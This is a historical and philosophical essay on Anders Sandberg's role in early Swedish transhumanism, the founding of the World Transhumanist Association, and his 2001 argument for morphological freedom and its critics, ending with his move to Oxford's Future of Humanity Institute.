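# Anders Sandberg, the World Transhumanist Association and early transhumanist thought

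## Swedish transhumanism and the World Transhumanist Association, 1996–2002

Anders Sandberg (born 1972) is a Swedish computational neuroscientist who has written on human enhancement, the emulation of brains in software, the risk of human extinction and the far future. In the 1990s he also helped organise the transhumanist movement, which holds that people can and should use technology and reason to go beyond their present biological limits. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Anders Sandberg*, he took a master's degree in computer science at Stockholm University in 1997 and a doctorate in computational neuroscience there in 2003. He worked at Oxford from 2006 to 2024, for most of that time at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). He had moved to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm by the time he recorded *Intelligence Eats Reality* with the podcast unNatural Selection.

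Transhumanists disagree about politics and the meaning of life. In a 2015 interview, published as Sandberg and Diéguez (2020), *Looking to the future of technology and human being*, Sandberg defined transhumanism as the view that the human condition is not fixed, that people can and should question and change it, and that they can use "applied reason" to do so. The definition does not specify the purpose of the change. Sandberg had surveyed transhumanists' writing on the meaning of life and found nearly every familiar position, from existentialism to Christianity. He also found libertarians, social democrats and anarchists among transhumanists.

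The best-organised transhumanists of the early 1990s were the Extropians, a mostly American current around the Extropy Institute. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the institute in 1992, four years after the first issue of their magazine *Extropy*. They coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. Their principles included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", a libertarian idea that More later replaced with "open society". The institute held conferences, but in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who was part of that milieu, thinks its email list was probably more important, and that many people first met transhumanist views there in the mid-nineties. He remembers Sandberg as one of the list's "more thoughtful regulars". Bostrom was a colleague who had known Sandberg for years when he wrote this, but the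 list's archive does show that Sandberg posted regularly.

Newcomers could also find the movement through Sandberg's web pages, a collection of transhumanist resources with a glossary. IAmTranshuman's *Anders Sandberg*, a later biography, describes these pages as perhaps his most important contribution to transhumanism and as a hub for people discovering it in the 1990s. Voice of the Shuttle's *Science, Technology, & Culture*, a university directory of web links, listed "Anders Transhuman Page" and called it a "remarkable page of futurist science speculation". This listing gives the biography's account some support, because it shows that people outside the movement had noticed the pages, but it doesn't show how many people visited them.

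### The Swedish association, Aleph and Eudoxa

Swedish transhumanism also started as a mailing list. Felix Ungman ran it, and people joined through friends or the Swedish association of young scientists, or after finding it online. Sandberg (1999) gives this account in *Re: History of ExI and Foresight?*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who had asked how organisations like the Extropy Institute started. Sandberg wrote that the members eventually decided to make it "a real association", and in 1996 they formally founded the Svenska Transhumanistförbundet as a nonprofit.

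Sandberg chaired the association from 1996 to 2000. The evidence for this comes from later biographies. The Lifeboat Foundation lists him as chairman for those years, while the introduction to the interview with Diéguez lists him as president. In his own 1999 message, Sandberg credits Ungman with the list and uses "we" for everything after that, so the message gives little indication of who did what at the founding.

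Members of the Swedish association met socially, wrote a handbook, organised courses and seminars, and went to conferences. The handbook mixed texts translated from English with original work in Swedish, and the German group De:Trans talked of producing a German edition. Christian Weisgerber mentioned that plan on the list in August 1999, and also called the Swedes "the most advanced of the national transhumanist associations in Europe". In *Re: Spreading Transhumanism*, Sandberg (1999) thanked him and pointed out that the Swedes had had it easy, with no competition until recently.

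Nearly all of this relied on volunteers, which, as Sandberg put it, "keeps costs down but makes progress slow". His remedy was Aleph, a name members had for some time used more or less interchangeably with the association's own. In September 1999 he described Aleph as a separate body in the making, a small for-profit think tank that would let members earn money by writing and teaching. Waldemar Ingdahl, another of the Swedish organisers, had argued at a conference that June that transhumanism ought to be a livelihood as well as a hobby.

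The commercial side won. In June 2001, Ingdahl (2001) announced in *Back in da hood* that the Swedish Transhumanist Association was "dead and buried", added "Good riddance", and introduced its replacement, a commercial think tank named Eudoxa. Eudoxa had already placed articles in magazines, including one run by the Swedish employers' think tank, and given talks at Swedish army conferences. Sandberg co-founded Eudoxa in 2000, according to the EA Forum's biography of him. Eudoxa looks very much like the plan for Aleph under a new name, although Ingdahl presented it as the association's successor and did not mention Aleph.

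Ingdahl was less triumphant later. In his slides for a 2018 talk, *Transhumanism in Sweden* (Ingdahl, 2018), he placed the heading "Millennial downshift and brain drain" directly after the 1999 conference and warned that informal structures look cheap to run but lose the interest of their most capable participants. He does not name the people who left, but Sandberg, who moved to Oxford in 2006, is an obvious candidate.

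### Why Bostrom launched the WTA

The World Transhumanist Association (WTA) came two years after the Swedish association. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, made what he called an unofficial announcement on 2 February 1998, after some earlier discussions. The mission statement in *Announcement: World Transhumanist Association* (Bostrom, 1998) opens with the aim of "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". The WTA planned to do this through a *Journal of Transhumanism*, conferences, better-informed media coverage and a web site. It also promised to make the public aware of both the risks and the benefits of the new technologies. Membership was free.

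Looking back in 2005, Bostrom gave two further motives. The WTA was to be a general organisation for transhumanists "across the political spectrum", free of the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings. Neither motive appears in the February statement, so some of this may be hindsight. However, the draft principles that Bostrom circulated the following month describe transhumanism as politically neutral, which supports the political motive. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, an essay from inside the movement, also contrasts extropian libertarianism with a "liberal democratic" WTA.

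The new association could still seem cultish. Kamphuis (1998), who spoke at its first conference in June 1998, recounts in *Transvision '98* that another hotel guest asked the participants whether they were a religious cult. Kamphuis also describes how Bostrom began his talk about the WTA by having everyone close their eyes, recall the greatest moment of their lives, and imagine a far better future that lasts forever. Kamphuis found the exercise compelling and also "rather 'cultish'".

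Membership grew from 120 at the end of May 1998 to 275 by October, 466 by the following February and about 650 by July. Joining was free, so these figures measure curiosity more than commitment. In October, Bostrom (1998) wrote in *WTA Update 2* that transhumanism "needs to become utterly mainstream". In February, Bostrom (1999) complained in *WTA Update 3* that members were eager to help but had no idea how, and that a central mailing list was a poor way to get practical things done. Local groups seemed to do better, and he gave the Dutch group Transcedo and the Swedish group Aleph as examples.

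The WTA made slow progress on scholarship, its stated purpose. The journal had published two papers by October 1998, the second by the economist Robin Hanson on whether explosive growth was near, and a survey of attitudes to cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) followed that winter. In July 1999, Bostrom (1999) reported no new papers in *WTA Update 4*, though the editors had rejected several. He also advertised a £5,000 prize for the best paper of the year. In September 2002, Hughes (2002) reported in *WTA NEWS September 22, 2002* that the members had chosen the name Human Futures Institute for a planned think tank, which was to support academic and policy work on transhumanist subjects. The think tank still had to raise its money. Bostrom's Oxford institute, FHI, opened three years later.

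### Drafting the Transhumanist Declaration

The WTA's first collective work was a statement of belief, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, which Bostrom (1998) posted on 27 March 1998. Volunteers had been discussing its seven principles on one of the association's lists. The statement begins by predicting that technology will radically change humanity, then calls for serious study of the consequences. Principles 3 and 4 advocate openness rather than prohibition and assert a moral right, for those who wish, to extend their mental and physical capacities. The sixth calls for forums for rational debate and a social order able to act on the results. The seventh declares support for "scientific humanism" along with political neutrality.

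The fifth principle describes two possible tragedies. In one, "ill-motivated technophobia" and needless bans keep the benefits from arriving. In the other, intelligent life goes extinct "because of some disaster or war involving advanced technologies". The second shows a concern with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, in 1998, well before the subject became Sandberg's profession. The concern recurred the next year, when den Otter (1999), who had commented on the draft, described the movement's annual conference to newcomers in *TransVision 2000 mailing list* and listed among its topics the "very significant dangers of war or accidents with advanced technologies". However, the fifth principle doesn't estimate how likely such a disaster is or propose a way to prevent one, and it gives extinction no more weight than technophobia.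 Only the version that the WTA's successor, Humanity+, adopted in March 2009 uses the term "existential risks" and makes reducing them an urgent and well-funded priority.

Bostrom listed thirteen people under the March 1998 draft of the Declaration as having "contributed comments", with Sandberg second. He did not record who had suggested which words. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 2009), on the Humanity+ website, lists 22 "authors". The first twelve are Bostrom's commenters in the same order, minus what looks like a duplicate entry. Sandberg can therefore be called an author of the Declaration in the same sense as everyone else who sent in comments, but his share in the text is unknown.

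One exchange shows Sandberg influencing how Bostrom defined transhumanism. On 8 April 1998, in *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom (1998) announced that the newly retitled text "will have to do for now", and turned to how to explain transhumanism in one sentence. He used to call it a philosophy holding that people "can and should use technology" to overcome their biological limits and so change the human condition. Sandberg's current version was the idea that people can improve the human condition "above and beyond the current stage", by "rational means" and in a "life affirming way". After reading it, Bostrom redefined transhumanism as the idea that technology *will* dramatically transform the human condition, and that using "rational methods" to overcome our biological limits is "a good thing".

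The rational methods in Bostrom's new definition plainly come from Sandberg's rational means. Bostrom changed "philosophy" to "idea" and dropped "life affirming". The largest change was the addition of a forecast, which was in neither man's earlier definition but resembles the first article of the Declaration. This makes the new definition stranger than the two before it, since someone who wanted radical enhancement but doubted that it would ever arrive would have counted as a transhumanist under Sandberg's wording but not under Bostrom's new one. In 2015, Sandberg still referred to reason and the human condition. In the recent interview with unNatural Selection, at least in its automatic transcript, he says that we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations, which is almost exactly the sentence Bostrom abandoned in 1998.

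Sandberg's part in the WTA's other founding document, the Transhumanist FAQ, is better documented. The association finished the text, about 15,000 words long, by February 1999. More than fifty people commented on the drafts. Bostrom, who produced the FAQ and was the only person to see all the drafts, names four people who contributed "major parts and ideas": the British utilitarian David Pearce, Max More, the disability rights activist Kathryn Aegis, and "the walking encyclopedia Anders Sandberg", then a neuroscience student. His account distinguishes Sandberg from the many commenters, which the Declaration's list does not.

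### TransVision, 1998 to 2000

The people on these lists first met as a European group at TransVision, in the small Dutch town of Weesp, on 5–7 June 1998. Transcedo organised the meeting, which was small enough that Staring (1998) warned in the invitation, *TransVision '98*, that the hotel would need extra beds for more than 27 guests. Sandberg spoke on how to lead a transhuman life. According to Kamphuis, he discussed what a person could already do and emphasised the human motivational system. Kamphuis was short of sleep and referred readers to Sandberg's web site for the details.

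Aleph hosted the next meeting in Stockholm in June 1999, in a former prison converted into a conference hotel. (Sandberg (1999), in *Transhumanists go to jail!*, places it at Långholmen and Bostrom at "Kumla Hotell"; Sandberg's group made the arrangements, so his account is more reliable.) Participants came from seven countries, including South Africa. Sandberg presented then-available methods of intelligence amplification. The meeting also discussed recruitment, and he noted that advertising transhumanism directly did not seem to work. People joined when they discovered a movement that shared ideas they already had, which is perhaps the best argument for taking his web pages seriously as a way into it. The Swedish writer and musician Alexander Bard, who was not a believer in the project, suggested that transhumanism might do better as a social network than as a philosophy.

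Bostrom (2000), *FW: TVMM*, includes a provisional programme for the third conference, in London in July 2000, with Sandberg's "The neuroscience of uploading" as the opening lecture. The programme lists only the talk's title and does not confirm that it took place. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means copying the functional structure of a particular brain into software that runs as that brain would. The subject was close to Sandberg's doctoral work. In a discussion of uploading that March, Sandberg (2000), in *Re: will "authentic self" uploading ever be possible?*, explained that he was studying how memories might pass from the hippocampus to the cortex. He wrote that there was no real evidence that they could, and that his own research seemed to show one part of the brain training another to perform the same function, which was probably a rather special case.

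Over three years, his subjects moved from habits and motivation to existing aids to intelligence, and then to a technology that did not exist. The first two talks belong to a practical, self-improving strand of transhumanism that is easy to forget now. The third anticipates the technical roadmap on brain emulation that he and Bostrom wrote at Oxford. His best-known talk, on the right to modify one's own body, followed in 2001.

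### The 2002 board and the co-founder question

The WTA became a formal membership organisation around the start of 2002, with a constitution, annual dues and an interim board. On 20 January its secretary, the bioethicist James Hughes, published the names of the nine board members. *WTA Officers and Membership* (Hughes 2002) lists Bostrom as chair and Sandberg as one of four members without portfolio, along with Pearce, Yudkowsky and Ziana Astralos, who maintained the Extropy Institute's web site. Hughes was partly answering a complaint, since some people had taken his left-wing views for the association's, and he stressed that extropians had a healthy share of its decision-making.

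Sandberg's seat lasted about four months. Full members voted from 6 to 12 May, with fifteen candidates for ten places. Yudkowsky (2002) forwarded the newsletter with the result in *News of the World Transhumanist Association*. Six interim members kept their seats, including Bostrom, Hughes and Yudkowsky, but Sandberg and Pearce are not among the ten winners. The newsletter does not list the losing candidates, so it is unclear whether Sandberg stood and lost or did not stand. There is no sign of a quarrel. In September Hughes advertised a talk that Sandberg was to give at a symposium on biotechnology and enhancement in Copenhagen, and praised his visualisation of the Extropians' email list.

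IAmTranshuman credits Sandberg with co-founding both the Swedish association and, in 1998, the WTA. The documents from 1998 offer little support for the WTA claim. Bostrom signed the February announcement alone. Later that month Bostrom (1998), in *WTA mailing list*, told volunteers that those who had written to "me or Dave", meaning Pearce, were already on the new list, and in October he and Pearce signed the update to members together. At Weesp, with Sandberg present, Bostrom talked about why he had founded the association. The May 2002 newsletter names Bostrom and Pearce as the founders, as does Bostrom's history. These last two accounts are official or interested and might well omit a third founder, but they agree with what people wrote at the time.

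A picture on the WTA's new web site places Sandberg close to the project in its first week, though it does not show that he helped run it. Three days after the announcement, the artist Natasha Vita-More admired the image, a world with eight silver spokes, and asked whether it might become the logo. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: World Transhumanist Association*, explained that it was Sandberg's computer-generated work "Escaton", adding that "it was me who put it there" and that others he had shown it to were not very excited. Sandberg may also have taken part in the discussions before February, which would strengthen his case, but Bostrom did not say who was in them.

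The claim that Sandberg co-founded the WTA most likely grew out of his early and valued contributions to the Declaration and the FAQ, which Bostrom calls the WTA's founding documents. More than fifty people contributed to these documents, and all of them would be co-founders if contributing were enough.

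## The 2001 talk and paper on morphological freedom

Morphological freedom is the right to modify one's own body or leave it unmodified. Sandberg argued for it at the fourth TransVision conference, in Berlin in June 2001, and the written version of his talk became the standard defence of the idea. His earlier TransVision talks had mostly covered practical methods of enhancement. Sandberg (2001) wrote in *Morphological Freedom* that this one would deal "more with the whys than the hows". The German association De:Trans hosted the meeting at an airport hotel. Prengel's (2001) announcement, *Transvision 2001, June 22-24, Berlin*, also listed a talk by Bostrom on how humanity might go extinct.

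Sandberg posted the text to a transhumanist email list that August, calling it "somewhat extended (and likely far more dry)" than the speech. Max More and Natasha Vita-More reprinted it in *The Transhumanist Reader* in 2013. People who quote the 2001 talk are therefore quoting the written text. It includes a remark that few in the audience remembered Dana International, the transgender Israeli singer who had won the Eurovision Song Contest three years earlier. Sandberg found this amusing and took it as a sign that changing sex had gone from outrageous to merely unusual.

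The term came from More. In a glossary that he revised in December 2001, More (2001) dates his definition to April 1992 and describes morphological freedom as "the ability to alter bodily form at will", by means including surgery, genetic changes and uploading. More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* instead cites a 1993 publication, alongside Sandberg's paper. More was describing a power that people might one day have, and Sandberg turned it into a moral right, a claim about how others may treat a person.

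### From a right to life to a right to change

Sandberg derives the right from more familiar ones, borrowing many of the arguments from the writers Ingemar Nordin and Tibor Machan:

1. People have a right to life, meaning that others may not prevent them from surviving. No other right means anything without it.
2. They have a right to seek happiness, since there is little point in a freedom to live without at least the chance of a happy life.
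3. Both of these require freedom. People have to act in order to survive, and they disagree about what happiness is. Even people with identical goals disagree about how to reach them, so they need room to try different approaches.
4. Life and freedom require a right to one's own body, because whoever can threaten a person's body can make that person obey.
5. Freedom and the right to one's body together yield a right to change that body. If someone's pursuit of happiness requires dyeing their hair or changing their sex, they must be free to do so.

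Sandberg also argues that freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity, because thinking is not separate from the body. A ban on changing the brain's structure, he says, would keep people from mental states they could otherwise have reached.

The last step on the list is the weakest. The case for a right to one's body is about other people's power, because someone who can hurt you can make you do what they want. That is a good reason to forbid assault and forced surgery, but it isn't a reason to allow tattoos, because a government that bans tattoos doesn't gain that kind of power over anyone. So the right to change one's body has to rest on the general right to freedom, and it can't extend further than that right does. Most people who believe in liberty accept some limits on it, such as a limit on playing the drums at three in the morning, even if someone's happiness requires it.

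Sandberg needs a reason to exempt changes to the body from the ordinary limits on freedom, and he doesn't really give one. He accepts that people have obligations to one another, but says that these cannot overrule basic rights, and that it is "never acceptable" to override someone's right to life or morphological freedom. He makes no explicit exception for harm to others. Adam Keiper objected to this absoluteness in The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of transhumanism. A commenter there challenged him to find a single transhumanist who would let people implant nuclear weapons in themselves. Presumably there isn't one, but this concedes Keiper's point. Sandberg could easily limit morphological freedom by appealing to other people's right to life, but he would then have to drop the claim that overriding morphological freedom is "never acceptable".

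The starting points are also open to doubt. Sandberg later applied the same derivation to a proposed bill of rights for cyborgs in his blog post *Review of the cyborg bill of rights 1.0*. He admitted there that the fundamental rights still needed a justification, and advised readers to "just use your favorite justifications".

Sandberg derives a negative right, meaning a right to non-interference. Nobody may force a person to change or prevent them from changing, but nobody has to help. He gives the example of wanting green skin, which he says is his own problem and which other people need not support. Compassion might create a duty to help, but he leaves this outside what he calls the "skeletal rights framework".

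Sandberg also limits the argument to informed, consenting adults. He sets aside mentally ill people, "pre-persons" and deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems, on the grounds that every ethical system has "messy borderlands". Excluding the first two seems fair. Motivation is harder to set aside, because it was a theme of his 1998 talk at Weesp and because his argument from freedom of thought supports letting people change their brains. Someone who changes what they want is consenting on behalf of a later self with different wants, and a fair number of the more interesting enhancements would change people's wants to some degree.

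### Protection against coercive medicine

Sandberg calls the second argument, which does not depend on the derivation, "possibly the most compelling." He argues that people need the right as protection from governments and other powerful groups that might impose medical changes on them. He thinks banning the technology would not work because people in many countries are developing it for legitimate reasons. A widely accepted right to control changes to one's own body would make compulsory change harder to defend.

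Sandberg gives a political reason for going beyond a right to refuse treatment, though that right alone would seem to be enough for this purpose. He argues that support for purely protective rules rises and falls with how threatened people feel, and fear of a new technology fades as it becomes familiar. A rule that also protects something people want keeps its support. This is an empirical prediction, and the opposite could easily happen, because people who love a new treatment may have the least patience for those who refuse it.

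Sandberg also argues that governments and large organisations have committed the worst abuses of biomedicine, because central power "broadcast[s] error", spreading one bad decision to everybody, while an individual's mistake affects only that individual. This argument works well for surgery on one adult, but less well for changes that pass to children or that others feel they must copy to keep up.

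Sandberg's main example is a cost-conscious official in a country with a national health service, in a near future where doctors can restore function to many disabled people. The official sees disability as a very expensive "lifestyle". Curing everyone would save money and, in the official's view, benefit society. Many disabled people would be glad of a cure, but others have built their disability into their self-image, often with great effort, and experience the offer of a cure as an attack on their dignity. Forcing it on them would violate their autonomy.

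Sandberg thinks a ban on compulsory treatment would be better than nothing but not enough. Officials could still publicly call people who refuse treatment irresponsible or accuse them of wasting public resources. Disabled people would also need a recognised right to have a different body, with legal protection from discrimination and a public ethic of tolerance.

This is the best passage in the paper, but its example supports a stronger right than the one Sandberg derives. He defines morphological freedom as a right to be left alone, and the official in the second version of the story does leave people alone. The official could even stop paying for wheelchairs and carers without forcing anyone to change. Protection from discrimination, by contrast, puts duties on employers and landlords, and someone has to pay for an "expensive lifestyle".

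Sandberg argues against protecting only people whose bodies differ through accident or illness. He says the line between curing and augmenting is blurring, as with cochlear implants, and that any rule based on what counts as a natural body will seem arbitrary and need constant revision. Synapsis' *Therapy or Enhancement* (2025), an essay that discusses morphological freedom, partly supports him by arguing that the boundary between therapy and enhancement depends on which traits a culture values.

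The blurring also makes it harder to decide what a health service should pay for. When Sandberg wrote, Sweden had stopped subsidising Viagra and the weight-loss drug Xenical as "lifestyle medication". Patients could apply for an exception, but the Cabinet decided each case, so politicians judged medical need and the details became public. Sandberg mentions a guaranteed baseline of care, private treatment beyond it, and vouchers, but doesn't choose between them. He also likes a definition of disease from Robert Freitas, a writer on nanomedicine, which counts a failure of *desired* functioning as disease. Under that definition, a deaf person who is content to be deaf need not be ill, while someone who wants a better memory perhaps is. The definition respects patients' wishes but gives a health service little help in deciding how to spend a fixed budget.

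In the email discussion that followed, one reader singled out the "right to remain handicapped". Sandberg replied that self-professed transhumanists had angered disabled people by not accepting that right, and that handling things "a bit more smartly" could win valuable allies. Another reader asked what currently threatened morphological freedom. Sandberg pointed to medical establishments, which allowed little beyond curing disease and elective surgery, and to restrictions on drugs that alter the mind or performance. He did not expect a rush to radical change even without these limits, since most people have a human-looking self-image and would find it hard to give up.

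### Human nature, conformity and price

Critics of enhancement often say that it would disrupt human nature. Sandberg answers that human nature, if there is such a thing, seems to include self-definition and the will to change, because no known culture has lacked them. He sees no contradiction in a human nature that includes the desire to overthrow it. But a critic can agree that the urge to change is part of human nature and still think that other parts, such as attachment to one's children, deserve protection from it. A more basic difficulty is how anyone would find out what human nature includes. Goldin (2026), in *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, raises this question for those who want to preserve human nature, and it also applies to Sandberg's claim about self-definition.

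Sandberg expects people to choose varied bodies rather than the same fashionable one, because Western societies increasingly value individuality, and whenever a majority adopts something, a noticeable minority defines itself by refusing. This argument relies on a cultural trend of the 1990s. He admits that peer pressure and prejudice remain strong, and the official he mentions shows how a government could add to them.

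Keiper, in The New Atlantis, thinks the reliance on tolerance is self-defeating, because tolerance is a shared value that a society has to teach and practise, and a freedom that rejects all norms would weaken it. This would be a good objection to someone who rejected all norms, but Sandberg says in the same passage that people have obligations to each other and need each other, which Keiper does not quote. Keiper's stronger point is that some 90 percent of fetuses diagnosed with Down syndrome are aborted, which he doubts is a sign of growing tolerance.

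Sandberg answers the objection about inequality almost entirely with a forecast. The fear that enhancement would split society into haves and have-nots depends on the procedures staying expensive, but he says the cost of technology generally falls exponentially relative to wages. He says technology also spreads in less than a human generation, which matters for treatments that affect descendants. He thinks differences in values, and regulations that keep prices up, may produce more inequality than the technology does.

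The price of computers did fall that way. Medicine fits this pattern less well, because much of the cost is skilled labour, and whoever controls a treatment may have no reason to sell it cheaply. A commenter on the blog Amor Mundi (2008) could not afford about $10,000 of dental work, although the necessary technology had existed for at least forty years. This single case shows that some people may be unable to afford even an old technology, though it is little evidence about enhancement in general.

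Leon Kass, the American bioethicist, had warned in *The New Republic* a month before the Berlin conference that biomedicine might bring about Huxley's *Brave New World*. Sandberg replies in two sentences at the end, saying that he "completely disagree[s]" and believes morphological freedom would express what is truly human even further. His argument about coercion addresses a Brave New World that a state imposes, but not one that people choose, one treatment at a time, because each treatment makes life more pleasant.

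### Disability, consent and children

Sandberg had called disabled people natural allies of transhumanism. Heather Bradshaw and Ruud ter Meulen examined this claim in a 2010 paper that contrasts his views with those of James Hughes on whether disabled people are obliged to enhance themselves. They mainly warn that a society that only refrains from interfering may abandon people who need help, and that one that helps may oppress them by imposing its own idea of a good body. Wolf Schweitzer, who uses a prosthetic arm, sets out their argument at length in swisswuff's *A Transhumanist Fault Line Around Disability*.

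The fault line in the title is between two ideas of freedom. The first, that people are free when nobody interferes with the ends they already have, fits well with disability studies. The second, that some ends are objectively better and freedom means reaching them, fits badly with it. Sandberg's negative right belongs with the first idea, so it avoids a duty to enhance and is still open to the charge of abandonment.

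Part of the argument against such a duty is that people don't know what it is like to be enhanced, just as a chimpanzee doesn't know what it is like to be human. Even sighted teachers lack a realistic understanding of what their partially sighted pupils experience, though the difference between them is much smaller. If nobody can tell in advance that an enhancement will be good for everyone, nobody can owe it to society to have one. The choice has to be the individual's, with a real option to refuse the technology or remove it afterwards. Schweitzer adds a practical example from his own life. He can take off a socket prosthesis and swap it, while a bolt implanted in the bone ties the patient to a surgical team.

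Hall (2019), in *New Chapter Published*, rejects the alliance altogether. She argues that transhumanist arguments for radical enhancement are "inimical to disability justice projects" because they rely on denigrating disabled bodies and lives. Her objection applies much more to a duty to enhance than to Sandberg's position, since he defends the right to stay disabled. Still, he describes disability as something people accept, circumvent or overcome. Hughes (2010), in *Defining Disability in an Age of Enhancement*, explains the "social model", which holds that the barriers come as much from society's refusal to accommodate people as from their bodies. Sandberg barely considers that possibility in his example of the official.

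Dale Carrico, a political theorist and fierce critic of transhumanism, reworked the idea most thoroughly. In *Keep Your Laws Off My Body* (2004), Carrico took the term from Sandberg's essay and used it for a broad feminist politics of choice. Carrico then criticised the original in *The Politics of Morphological Freedom* (2006), published on Amor Mundi. Carrico argued that nearly everyone feels they own their body, but societies differ enormously over what follows from this, so anyone who derives a list of rights from the feeling is passing off local conventions as natural. Carrico also saw a bias towards intervention in many versions of the idea, and wanted diversity to count for as much as modification.

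Carrico's larger demand is that people have trustworthy information, a basic income and universal healthcare, because real consent requires them. Carrico argues that a poor person who agrees to a risky procedure for money has not consented in any sense worth protecting. The worry is sound, but if these requirements were strict conditions, hardly anyone alive could consent even to a minor procedure such as a tattoo. Carrico does allow that other democrats might propose different sets of entitlements.

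Activists have been less particular about the details. The Anarchist Library reprinted Sandberg's text as *Morphological Freedom* for a very different political readership. Zoltan Istvan, the Transhumanist Party's presidential candidate, took a "Transhumanist Bill of Rights" to the US Capitol on 14 December 2015, as Fuller (2016) recounts in *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism*. The bill's third article upholds morphological freedom but includes the exception for harm to others that Sandberg had left out.

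That exception matters most for children. Sloat's *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy* contrasts the idea with a letter from the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that opposes heritable genetic modification. The letter says there is no medical justification for altering the genes of a future child, and warns of "high-tech consumer eugenics" in which affluent parents buy socially preferred traits. Strictly, this misses Sandberg's argument, because he claimed the right only for consenting adults. But his paper invites the objection by listing germline modification among the coming possibilities and criticising the idea that children have a right to be born with an unmodified genome. A right to one's own body does not support editing an embryo, because the parent is changing someone else's body.

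### The later essay on limits

Sandberg returned to the subject in a talk he called "essentially a continuation" of the 2001 talk, and then in a chapter for the French collection *L'humain et ses prothèses*. *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body* starts with people who have already changed themselves. For the last 25 years of his life, the mathematician Paul Erdős took amphetamines while solving problems. Todd Huffman had a magnet implanted in a fingertip that let him feel motors and live cables. Erik Sprague, "The Lizardman", has tattoos, implants, sharpened teeth and a split tongue.

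Only Erdős fits the usual definition of enhancement, an increase in some existing capacity. Sandberg calls Huffman's magnet an extension, a new ability whose value Huffman could discover only by having it, and Sprague's project is self-expression. The distinction gives Sandberg a better answer to the fear of conformity than he had in 2001. Enhancements might converge on a few popular improvements, but new senses and lizard skin make people differ from one another and are partly meant to be unusual.

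The right itself has become weaker. Sandberg now describes it as a liberty to change one's body combined with a claim that others not interfere, and he says that other moral duties limit the liberty. In 2001 obligations to others could not overrule it. He also concedes that the bare framework of rights does not help to judge limits until one says what grounds it, and takes three possible grounds from the philosopher Patrick Hopkins:

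- **Autonomy.** If the right exists to protect people's capacity to govern themselves, it can't cover changes that destroy this capacity.
- **Interests.** If it exists because it helps people flourish, it excludes changes that defeat their interests, such as a permanent loss of cognitive ability in nearly all cases. Extensions are hard to justify on this basis, unless curiosity counts as an interest.
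- **Human nature.** If people are by nature self-changing, as Pico della Mirandola suggested in 1486, then this openness is the one trait they may not remove.

These are substantial concessions, because the 2001 paper allowed adults to modify themselves according to their desires, and each of these grounds means that some desires no longer justify a modification. Sandberg does not choose among the grounds, so he leaves the exact limit undecided.

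Sandberg proposes assessing safety by looking at how people handle risk, since the benefits of a new sense or a work of body art are too personal to weigh against it. Huffman carefully analysed how to make his implant safer, which suggests that he was acting rationally. To separate self-experiment from self-harm, Sandberg suggests asking whether the person would still do it with a medical professional and complete pain relief. Even some people who drill holes in their own skulls pass this test. However, people for whom the ordeal is part of the meaning could fail it, and Sandberg reports that many in the body modification community find the experience spiritual.

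Some limits may come from people's own preferences. In a survey of students that he cites, 35 to 54 percent were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, rote memory or mathematical ability, but only 13 percent would enhance their empathy and 9 percent their kindness. They wanted to improve their abilities while remaining who they were. The survey shows what students say they would choose, which doesn't settle what they should be allowed to choose.

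He also offers a new argument for the right. Nobody can know what a modification is like without trying it, so a society that allows John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living" gains information that later, more cautious users can rely on. Sandberg suggests that the experimenters may in return have a social obligation to document what happens to them. The 2001 paper did not include such an obligation.

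His reply to the disability critics is less satisfying. He answers the charge that transhumanists value some "supernormal" body above disabled ones by saying that no body can be best in every respect, so a freedom to choose one's body cannot imply a single ideal. Gregor Wolbring, a scholar of disability, had argued that a merely negative right lets the most able set the standard and leaves others dependent on altruism. Sandberg treats this objection and Carrico's demand for real consent as largely a dispute between liberals and social democrats about resources, and notes that both critics want a far stronger right than the one he proposes. He adds that richer societies can afford more positive rights. But his own example of the official had already shown why disabled people might need more than non-interference, and he does not return to it.

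## The move to Oxford and research on existential risk

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. James Martin, a British writer on computing who saw the 21st as a "make or break century", funded it. His Oxford school for interdisciplinary research gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, thinks the most surprising thing about the institute is that it ever started, because academic funders like prestige, a track record and a clear home discipline, and FHI had none of these.

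The WTA had wanted to turn transhumanism into an academic discipline. FHI said on its first website that it would study how technology may "change human beings and transform the human condition". This wording is close to Bostrom's 1998 definition of transhumanism but does not use the term.

Sandberg moved to Oxford in 2006, after producing a travelling exhibition about the brain in Sweden, to work on ENHANCE, an EU project on the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that ran until 2008. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics shared the Oxford part of the project, which covered cognitive enhancement. Biographies usually place him at FHI from 2006, but the CV published by European Forum Alpbach lists him at the Uehiro Centre until 2007 and at FHI only after that. The difference probably mattered little day to day, because the two centres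 shared offices.

FHI then had three salaried researchers besides its director, and it needed grants. Sandberg says openly that ENHANCE was partly a way to get them. The team wrote the "deliverables" the EU wanted and used the project to keep time free for the questions they cared about more.

### Why evolution has not already done it

*Human Enhancement Ethics* (2008), the introduction to a volume that Bostrom edited with the philosopher Julian Savulescu, describes a divide between transhumanists and "bioconservatives", who believe that people should not substantially alter human biology. Sandberg's 2001 paper was firmly transhumanist, but the chapter he wrote with Bostrom for the edited volume starts from a bioconservative worry that the human body is too complicated for anyone to improve.

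Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, see some merit in this. Doctors already find it hard to repair the body, and Bostrom and Sandberg cite figures attributing 2 to 4 percent of deaths in the United States to medical treatment itself. They therefore propose a test for any enhancement, the "evolutionary optimality challenge": if the change would be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If nobody has a good answer, the change probably has an unnoticed drawback.

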